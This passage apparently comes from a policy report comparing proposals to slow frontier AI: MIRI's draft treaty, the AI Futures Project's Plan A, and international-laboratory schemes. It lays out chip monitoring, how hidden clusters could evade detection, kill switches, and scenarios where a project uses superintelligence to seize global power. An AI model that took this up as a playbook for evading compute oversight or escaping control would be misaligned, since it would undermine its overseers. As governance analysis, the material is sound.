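A cap on training is useless if developers can train in secret, so Article V would require every set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a facility that the government has declared to the Technical Body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard eight-chip servers would be within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would exceed it. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The rule would therefore apply to laboratories and small companies as well as hyperscalers, but to very few individuals.

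Scher and colleagues chose this number by working out what someone could do with an undeclared cluster. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A hobbyist could therefore do small training runs, but breaking the cap would take too long to be practical.

Governments would have 120 days to find their covered clusters, move them to declared sites and register every chip. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within a country, would normally require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction.

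The agreement does not require governments to buy the chips. Amazon could keep its large data center where it is and still own it. A university with 40 chips might have to move them into someone else's data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Legal ownership would change much less than physical control. Inspectors, cameras and power meters would monitor the chips continuously, and the operator would have to switch them off if the Technical Body could not verify what they were doing. Verification could also include remote switches that let the coalition's governing council disable chips.

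Finding the chips is a weak point. According to the draft's commentary, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but it is uncertain whether clusters of 1,000 would be, and those below 100 would be seriously difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the training cap in about 12 days. It would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a secret project of that size would not soon match the frontier by computing power alone. Governments could also use sales records, police investigations and whistleblowers to find it. Still, they could be confident only that nobody was exceeding the cap by a very large factor.

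Article VI would extend monitoring to chip factories. Officials would track new chips from fabrication to installation, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could usually sell chips to one another, but selling the machines that make them would require the governing council's unanimous consent. If the Netherlands and South Korea both joined, ASML would need American and Chinese approval to sell Samsung a machine for making AI chips. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

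### From fifteen council members to two

The governing body, the Executive Council, would start with two members, the United States and China. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of the Technical Body and amend the agreement. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore their recommendations.

MIRI's earlier plan concentrated power much less. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's leaders, gave the council 15 members. Five seats were for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries would be elected to the remaining ten. Most decisions needed only a majority, and a conference with one vote per country set overall policy. Developers had to report training runs in the middle band in advance, and could usually go ahead if the agency did not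 respond within 30 days.

According to the notes to that draft, a narrower arrangement might be preferable because governments may not trust an international agency with so much power, and because an agreement between two countries would be easier to start. The newer version also limits the agency's independence by letting either council member veto its decisions and by relying on American and Chinese intelligence services for much of the verification. The Technical Body would have to give those two governments everything it learned, including details of other countries' training runs. Under the earlier draft, it would have kept those details to itself unless it found a violation.

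The two-member council weakens verification. Any party could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the earlier draft, eight of the fifteen members could have overruled either of them. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries to spy on each other. This is realistic about how the two governments behave, but it would leave smaller countries with few ways to hold either of them to the agreement.

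### Why the agreement restricts research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year. To hold capabilities at the same level, governments would have to lower the training cap at the same rate, from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²³ in two years and 4 × 10²¹ in five. The five-year cap would be below the level at which the agreement now starts to require approval.

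The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, less than one after three and a fifth of one after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would by then have reached ordinary home computers. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, the slower rate that the Reason Foundation used in its analysis of California's law, this would take more than eight years.

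Miotti anticipated the problem and required governments to review the thresholds at least once a year, expecting that they would have to lower them. The draft from Scher and colleagues also allows lower limits. The head of the Technical Body could change them immediately in an emergency, but a change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Scher and colleagues consider government monitoring of home computers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would rather stop the research that makes training cheaper.

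Article VIII would restrict work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites that inspectors might miss, and on faster AI chips and the methods for making them. The Technical Body would classify this research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

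To verify compliance, American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, track their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But a ban on publishing certain methods would affect many of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. The draft's precedent is American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated some information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private.

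The research ban therefore takes away some freedom to do research in order to protect the freedom to run small clusters. If the ban slowed algorithmic progress, governments could leave small clusters alone for much longer. If it failed, they would have to either let the cap lose its effect or inspect ever smaller computers, and sudden advances would leave them little time to choose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

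### Enforcement and withdrawal

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If there were credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, a member could take what Article XII calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers, even in countries that never signed. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would have to state its purpose publicly and stop when the threat ended, and other members would agree not to retaliate.

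Scher and colleagues point out that countries already act this way toward nuclear programs, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian facilities in June 2025. They mention possible force explicitly because they think clear consequences deter violations. The Executive Council would review each action, but since it acts by consensus, either superpower could probably block a ruling against itself.

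A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then put its large clusters and chipmaking machines under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it would be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The arrangement would be much harder to undo from outside the council than an export rule, which an agency can repeal.

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment research has a years-long record of success and the world has strong controls on misuse. Another possible condition is a globally monitored AI development project, so the halt might end with only that project allowed to develop frontier AI.

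### The risk of authoritarian rule

Scher and colleagues admit that the centralized infrastructure, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers in their plan "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", but argue that racing is much more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A halt would give governments time to prevent this. To limit abuse of the agreement itself, they propose shared control, narrow powers and transparency.

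This comparison depends heavily on how soon superintelligence would arrive without a treaty. If it is a few years away, the draft would replace a future of very concentrated power with one in which two rival governments must agree. If it is decades away, the world would accept the surveillance long before it got the benefit. The comparison also leaves out less restrictive agreements, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which many companies would continue to develop AI. The "shared control" would belong to two governments, one of which is already authoritarian.

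*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes the opposite case. Its author, who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, considers the risk from misaligned AI real but objects to the common argument that the only downside of a slowdown is a little lost time, because the harm depends on how governments bring the slowdown about. Whoever controlled the world's compute would have great power, because the controls would need to be severe and compute matters so much. An aspiring autocrat could use that power to make authoritarian rule permanent, especially at a time of "rapid democratic backsliding". The author thinks such a future could be worse than extinction because it could contain vast suffering.

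The essay also challenges the comparison with nuclear inspections, which Scher and colleagues use throughout. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. To make sure that a power station doesn't divert its fuel, inspectors don't need to know anything about the homes and factories that use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so a regulator that wants to stop only the dangerous uses has to look at what people are computing. The author spent months searching for a technical method that would catch those uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

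Scher and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their inspectors would mostly need to distinguish training from inference, and with 2025 algorithms, training needs far faster connections between chips. A data center with slow connections between its chips could serve customers but not train a large model, and inspectors wouldn't have to read the customers' messages. This is more like inspecting a power station than the essay suggests. But it requires banning nearly all large-scale training, including harmless projects, unless officials grant an exception. For now it would also require inspectors on site, since chips with secure built-in monitoring could take another two to five years to develop.

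The answer was also stronger when the draft appeared. Its commentary says that as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence just by running. If models could automate much of AI research, it warns, governments would have to control inference too, through more invasive measures. If Amodei is right that AI already does much of this work, inspectors enforcing the agreement today would need to know what people were asking existing models to do, which is the kind of surveillance the essay's author fears. Someone who accepts that author's argument can still support milder controls, as the author does with some export controls and identity checks on cloud customers.

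## Plan A, a US–China agreement that keeps many companies

MIRI's draft treaty would halt frontier development almost everywhere, but the US–China agreement proposed in *AI 2040: Plan A* would let private developers keep building more capable models under limits that both governments enforce. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of the domestic pacing proposals, published the plan on July 9, 2026. Under the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the method as slowing research, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries.

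Plan A is a story told year by year from 2027 to 2040, with supplements on how the policies would work. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040* (2026), calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the next administration makes a deal with China. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, says Plan A's authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5% to 20%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites a range of 3% to 15%, along with the Plan A authors' estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

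### Licensing chips and data centers

The scenario assumes that each government will cheat if it can. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the agreement would deal with cheating.

The two governments would begin with new chips. The firms that design and make AI chips are all in the United States, China or places that depend heavily on one of them. The governments would tell these firms to ship only to licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to the factories. They would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the governments would trace many of the rest through sales records. The project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

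Old and new chips would go to licensed data centers, where the other country's auditors could check that the monitoring equipment worked. Alexander expects this equipment to take one or two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study from Oxford, estimates a few years, provided governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs special-purpose hardware in each data center, plus a separate facility that both countries trust to analyze sensitive data without revealing it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add no more than 1% to the cost of each new data center.

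Smuggling is a good test of the 98.5% figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and 4% of the world's. Nvidia's records for these chips list buyers who no longer have them. But many of the chips are probably in large data centers that inspectors could find anyway. And if the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, 660,000 H100-equivalents will be less than 0.1% of it by the end of 2029. The 98.5% figure therefore depends mostly on how well governments can track chips in the last two or three years before a deal.

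According to Alexander, the project calculates that a secret program using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The agreement does not simply hold AI at its present level, partly because hidden programs would eventually catch up.

### A rising ceiling and published research

From the early 2030s, the two governments would raise a limit on AI capabilities at the same time and at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would train models up to the limit and sell access to them. In the mid-2030s the governments would stop raising the limit, at about the level of the best human experts, and huge numbers of AIs would work on alignment. If alignment remained unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

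Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, including the architectures and alignment techniques, which the plan calls "total research transparency". Customers' conversations would not be public, and most of the training data would go into a restricted database that only AI auditors could search in full. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports the idea because outsiders could learn which methods are dangerous. Kokotajlo adds that a president might secretly order a company to make its models loyal to him, and the public would be more likely to notice if it could see how the company trained them.

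After 2030, companies could no longer publish the weights of newly trained models, though Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) says that nobody would hunt down existing open-weight models. The authors prefer published methods because stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes far less compute than training a new one from published methods. But only an organization with a large cluster can use those methods. A hospital that now runs an open-weight model on its own servers would have to rent newer models from a developer, the dependence Howard warned about in 2023.

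Alexander accepts that banning open-weight models is a real loss of freedom, but thinks they might disappear anyway, since few companies would give away something that cost $10 billion to train. Kokotajlo has since written that Plan A would still work without the ban. He accepts that terrorists would probably use open-weight models to engineer pandemics eventually, but thinks better defenses might prevent the worst outcomes. Dropping the ban would remove the part of the plan that most directly takes AI away from the public.

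### Ten companies in three to six countries

If governments adopt Plan A, about ten AI companies in three to six countries are expected to each have at least 25% as much compute as the leading company by 2035.

Plan A's proponents expect that, without a deal, the leading company will use its AI to build better AI, and its lead will grow until it or its government can overpower everyone else. Under Plan A, the ceiling would hold back the leader while published research let others catch up. Countries other than the US and China would receive a share of compute in exchange for joining. No company would have to merge, and governments would not own any of them.

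The forecast still allows one company to be very large. For example, one developer could have 31% of the world's AI compute and nine others a quarter as much each. The leader's share would then exceed the roughly 25% that Google owns now, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The ceiling would stop the leader from using its extra chips to build a much better model, but the leader could serve four times as many customers as any rival and would start far ahead if the agreement collapsed.

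The forecast would come true only if governments made companies give up their most valuable secrets. Kokotajlo expects the companies to resist and would accept independent auditors as a fallback. Auditors could spot unsafe methods, but rivals would not learn how to copy the good ones, so fewer companies would catch up. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that even full publication would help much. He cites Epoch AI's finding that better algorithms have become less important relative to compute since about 2018. If he is right, companies would need chips more than their rivals' methods to catch up.

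In the scenario, the American share of compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%. Total compute grows about 10,000-fold over the same period, so the United States would still end up with more than 4,000 times as much as it had. But a president would be giving up America's lead, which US export controls are meant to protect. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

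Authority would also be spread less widely than compute. The authors say more countries would have power over how the world governs AI, but Alexander describes the other members as observers who barely get a vote and agree to follow the rules in return for data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

### If the agreement collapses

All the computing power that companies build during the slowdown would still be there if the deal failed. Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought compares it to dry tinder in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast if the deal collapsed in 2033 (5²) and about 600 times as fast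 if it collapsed in 2040 (5⁴). Progress that would have taken a year with 2030's compute would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

Plan A would enforce the agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working. If one country broke the agreement, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centers without attacking its rival's homeland. Both would keep some older chips in storage, which would roughly restore the balance from before the deal.

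Davidson doubts a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, but here the country that catches a cheat has to strike, knowing it will lose its own data centers in return. China would have especially little reason to strike. In 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after both sides had destroyed each other's new data centers. The strikes would also have to hit chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, so they would destroy most of the physical economy. And if the intelligence explosion took only a day, leaders who deliberated for a weekend would act too late.

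Having more frontier companies makes this worse, because each one with enough chips could secretly start an intelligence explosion. Also, if some of Europe's data centers were within range of China and others within range of the United States, neither country could stop a European project alone.

The authors knew about the problem before publication and accept it for the sake of safety. With plenty of compute, developers can use large models that reason in readable text instead of relying on smaller models whose reasoning is opaque. Davidson agrees that this is a major advantage, but he would start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, because governments can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy them. The drawback of his approach is that new software can leak to hidden projects. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and he is sympathetic to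 Plan A overall.

One fix he suggests is to have reliable AI systems bomb the data centers of a country that cheats, without human approval. That might make the threat credible, but it would take one of the most important decisions in the agreement away from both governments.

### Central planning and state power

Krier regards Plan A as central planning, with a small group of officials deciding which research to permit and how much compute and how many robots the world could have. In his view, the proposal addresses the danger of companies concentrating power but overlooks that states were responsible for more of history's horrors. A repressive government would want monitoring equipment in data centers and the ability to shut down most of the world's training compute. The inspections would catch countries that broke the agreement, he says, but not officials who abused it. Krier has an interest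 in the outcome, as he jokingly acknowledges, because his employer would have to publish its research under Plan A.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* denies that the plan would create a global planner. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the public could examine the evidence behind a ban on a training method. The response also argues that the US government already has most of the powers Krier fears, since it can inspect data centers, direct companies under the Defense Production Act and use export controls to block a model. Alexander cites the government's temporary ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable in 2026, which lasted until the company promised more safeguards against hacking and terrorism.

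This reply is right about how much the government can already do, but it too readily treats the new powers as equivalent. A commenter on the post noted that using the existing powers uses up a government's political capital and that the government may lose in court. A switch that halts chips takes effect before any judge hears the case, and an American company could not sue Beijing for using one. One author conceded in the comments that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to do it badly. Kokotajlo also says transparency would not be enough to stop a president determined to become a dictator.

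Plan A has a better answer on competition. If its forecast of the present race is right, leaving AI to the market would also end with a few people in control, and the trial and error Krier prefers would have only months to work. Krier does not expect AI to leap ahead so suddenly, so he sees much less to gain from the new powers.

### Disputes and promises of privacy

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), by the writer 1a3orn, points out that Plan A explains in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's compute, but says very little about how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a training method is banned if "a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider it unsafe. Trade agreements normally include a procedure for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't win every time. Without one, the US and China could end up threatening each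 other's economies when they disagree over a technical question.

Either government could also use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, Beijing might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centers. Experts could argue for weeks over whether a research project was dangerous, whereas a missile launch is visible on radar.

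Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He believes that even a loose arrangement is better than the present one. 1a3orn suspects that they left out a procedure for settling disagreements because none would be acceptable to both countries, since neither would give a third country the deciding vote. MIRI's draft treaty does include a procedure, giving the US and China each a veto. The same veto in Plan A would make it difficult to ban a method that only one side considered dangerous, but both governments would know in advance what happens when they disagree.

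1a3orn's other major objection concerns privacy. Plan A would let companies run some AI services without keeping any record of what customers said, but only on 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a partial privacy guarantee and 100 billion with none, so if companies filled all three quotas, only about a millionth of the compute would offer full privacy. By then, businesses and politicians would rely on AI for much of their work. A government able to read their requests could monitor a rival's internal campaign work, and the ban on new open-weight models would leave the rival with no equally good private alternative.

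A country that secretly trained a banned model could lose its data centers, but Plan A has no comparable penalty for a country that stopped protecting privacy. Kokotajlo answered that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, which have fewer frontier companies in fewer countries. He was also willing to make the private share much larger, but a larger share would help only while governments respected it. Alexander also worries that a less idealistic government would keep the plan's restrictions and drop its safeguards.

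### Whether to begin with China

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project paid to criticize its drafts, thinks Plan A should start from domestic politics. He argues that AI will disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence. Republicans fear that companies will use it for censorship, Democrats fear the billionaires who own it, and China's leaders fear losing control of their population. Each government may therefore want to slow down for its own reasons. Treating a race as inevitable makes cooperation look naive and could help cause the race. Ngo also warns that leaders could use a top-down agreement to strengthen their power at home, and thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of domestic laws.

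Kokotajlo has moved toward this position. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects Chinese companies to slow down along with American ones. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz defends the original emphasis, arguing that officials in Washington already think in terms of a race and would dismiss a plan that ignored it.

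Ngo also objects to how the story ends. In 2040 the governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and the Chinese government continue to make ordinary policy. Alignment has been a mature science for only two years by then. Ngo thinks most people could not understand such a change in that time, let alone consent to it, and that a coordinated handover would leave the decision to international regulators instead of each country's citizens. According to Mowshowitz, the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Ngo says Plan A mixes recommendations with predictions, so readers can't tell whether the authors want this ending or merely consider it the best they can get.

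### Existing chokepoints and new powers

Plan A relies on the same few chip designers and factories as today's export controls. Alexander considers the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China a substantial part of what Plan A needs. However, Plan A would extend similar checks to every large data center in the world, including those owned by American companies.

| Subject | Powers in use in 2026 | What Plan A would add |
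|---|---|---|
| New chips | US licenses for some exports | Licenses for all buyers, with American and Chinese inspectors at factories |
| Data centers | Security conditions on some exports | Registration and inspection by both governments |
| Training | Reports and safety frameworks for frontier models | A capability ceiling and compulsory publication of research |
| Stopping AI | Orders to companies under national law | Switches and physical destruction controlled by a rival government |

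The measures in the first two rows mostly use existing chokepoints, apart from the Chinese inspectors, while those in the last two create new authority. Companies would still own their chips, and more of them could build frontier models, but the permitted level of AI would depend on the US and Chinese governments.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this kind of authority is less dangerous than it looks. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he distinguishes the power to stop AI for everyone from the power to cut off chosen people while exempting oneself. Plan A gives governments something closer to the first, which is harder to exploit, but this depends on retaliation. China's messages keep only American chips running, so if the United States didn't retaliate, China could shut those chips down and keep using its own.

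By December 2026 the two governments had made no such agreement. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China said in its account that the countries should keep AI under human control (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks.

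None of these announcements would let either country inspect the other's chips or limit its training runs. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities (IFP). Those preparations would be useful for Plan A, but both governments could still choose a different agreement.

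## A single international laboratory, or a new multinational competitor

Plan A would have governments supervise competing companies, while other proposals would have several governments build advanced AI in a shared laboratory. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that more than twenty countries fund.

The label "CERN for AI" covers two nearly opposite ideas. Some writers want an international laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced AI, which would force every other frontier developer to stop. Others want to add a laboratory that competes with the American and Chinese companies. Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, uses the label for a shared European facility, which he describes as a new constitution for Europe written in infrastructure instead of on paper. CERN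 itself has no legal monopoly, since any country may build a larger collider if it can afford one.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a legal monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The consortium would be exempt from this ban, whereas Miotti's draft treaty has no such exemption.

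A cap that low would affect companies far smaller than OpenAI, but specialized systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

Governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud companies to block larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That may work for a start-up that rents its chips, but Google and Meta own theirs, so a government would have to trust them or send inspectors. Members would later keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. They would also lower the cap as algorithms improved.

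Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. The computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, face prison for leaking secrets and promise not to join similar projects afterward. The paper suggests Singapore as a possible site because of its good relations with both the United States and China. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries from specialized AI.

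The need for secrecy would limit what the consortium could share with its members. If researchers found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model, someone could use the same method to make the largest models far more powerful. The consortium would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Governments that fund the laboratory and ban their own companies from competing with it might still not see all of its work.

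*Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, promises "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI through the consortium. Members' oversight would depend on who decides what the laboratory builds, but the original proposal contains no voting rules.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes voting rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His model is Intelsat, the international organization that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member countries invested capital, paid for the service and earned returns, and their votes depended on how much they used the system. COMSAT, a private company the US government had created for the purpose, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. Intelsat became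 a private company in 2001.

MacAskill's project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan could still invest. He admits that the founders would not represent most of the world's population, but doubts that the US would accept a broader group.

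The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop models that the project would own. Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project without its approval. They would also have to show that an approved model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. This limit is a thousand times higher than the consortium's. Renting the chips for a run that size would cost about $2.1 billion, so companies could continue much of their present work.

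Several rules would restrict the project. Its models could not be loyal to any one country or person, and it would prioritize helpful abilities over dangerous ones. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, and every founder's leaders could use kill switches. The project would encrypt the models' weights and divide the key into nine parts, so that any six founders, but no fewer, could unlock them together. Encryption protects stored weights better than weights in use, because running a model normally requires unlocked weights.

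The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### One vote under the draft rules

Voting power would depend on share ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that didn't join but obeyed the training limit would receive 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares would carry no votes.

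A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

Suppose the US wants to deploy a new model. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan agree, while Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea object. Six of the nine founders are in favor, which is exactly enough. But if the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes, the six have only 61.4% of the shares and would need another 5.3% from countries outside the founding group.

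The result could change if companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares. The total would then fall from 100 to 77, and every country's weight would rise. The table assumes that the obedient outsiders can vote with their 10%.

| In favor | Share if all equity counts | Share if companies own 23% and only voting shares count |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52.0% | 67.5% |
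| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 79.7% |
| All nine founders | 67.0% | 87.0% |

In the right-hand column, the US alone has two thirds of the votes. Under the rule above it would still need the consent of five other founders, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out that requirement. Under that text, the US could deploy the model even if every other member objected, so the other members' protection depends heavily on a single clause. MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, and this one would be easy to fix by counting all shares in the total or restoring the founders' consent.

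Even with that clause, the other members could never pass a major decision without the United States, because together they would have at most 48% of the votes. Major decisions include amending the treaty and enforcing the project's agreements, so the US could block any action against itself. The kill switches are meant to deal with this problem. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the proposal, MacAskill doubts that the US would accept them. He suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and destroy those chips if others broke the agreement. Germany, for example, could then withdraw its share of the computing power, but it could not stop the rest of the project.

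### What a monopoly would prevent, and what it would risk

The main argument for a monopoly is that a laboratory without rivals can pause more easily than companies that are racing each other. MacAskill thinks that even a pause of a few months could be extremely valuable while AI is improving itself.

A monopoly among allies would not end the race with China. MacAskill concedes that his project is less likely to include China than one led by the United Nations, and that excluding it could lead to racing or conflict. He would respond by building a bigger lead, with the project paying for training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts in exchange for more control over the final stages. The Multinational AGI Consortium, by contrast, would start with models that companies had already surpassed, so it depends much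 more on every capable country joining.

Another argument for a single laboratory is security, since one organization is easier to guard than ten companies, each with its own weights, employees and weaknesses. But a single successful theft would give the thief the best model in the world. Involving more governments also gives more people access, which MacAskill counts as a disadvantage compared with a purely American project.

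The monopoly would also make the laboratory's mistakes harder to catch. A flaw in its safety tests could go unnoticed because no competitor would be running different tests on similar models. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that the consortium could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, though this would somewhat weaken security. All of them would still answer to the same institution, and university researchers outside it could not legally train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP to check its results. MacAskill's higher limit would leave far more room for independent research.

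Countries outside the project would have no other source of frontier AI. Those that obeyed its rules would get a share of the profits and limited access to its models, and those that didn't would lose all AI-related trade. The members would decide which countries belonged in each group.

### A possible world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme outcome, in which the first project to build AGI ends up governing the world without anyone planning it. If alignment works, someone has to decide whose instructions the AI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then improves itself into superintelligence very quickly, the board would control a system far more capable than any rival's. The board might be able to automate most of the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence.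 It could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and whether one project can achieve it without outside help. Forethought doesn't know how likely it is, and says only that the evidence can't rule it out. If competitors caught up within months, or if factories and laboratories slowed AI progress, the project would be powerful but not supreme.

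A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could seize it first. A single country's project might give way if other countries threatened war or cut off its chip supply. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop, because it would face fewer such threats. But Forethought expects the coalition to be less likely to become a dictatorship, since members could resist if one of them turned authoritarian.

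MacAskill's voting rules weaken that protection. If the United States turned authoritarian, the other members could block its major decisions only if the rules still required the founders' consent or counted all the shares. They could not outvote it on ordinary questions. They would have to use the kill switches, which MacAskill doubts the US would allow.

Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that every country governs. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. It adds that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a much larger improvement than moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion. The arithmetic is right, but Forethought counts everyone in a member country as having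 a say. Dutch voters would influence a government that held about 2% of the shares, and people in India would have almost no influence.

These concerns are part of why Forethought wants the first arrangement to be temporary. An expiry date would help only if the members could still enforce it after the project had become very powerful. Forethought also recommends fixing each country's voting share, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.

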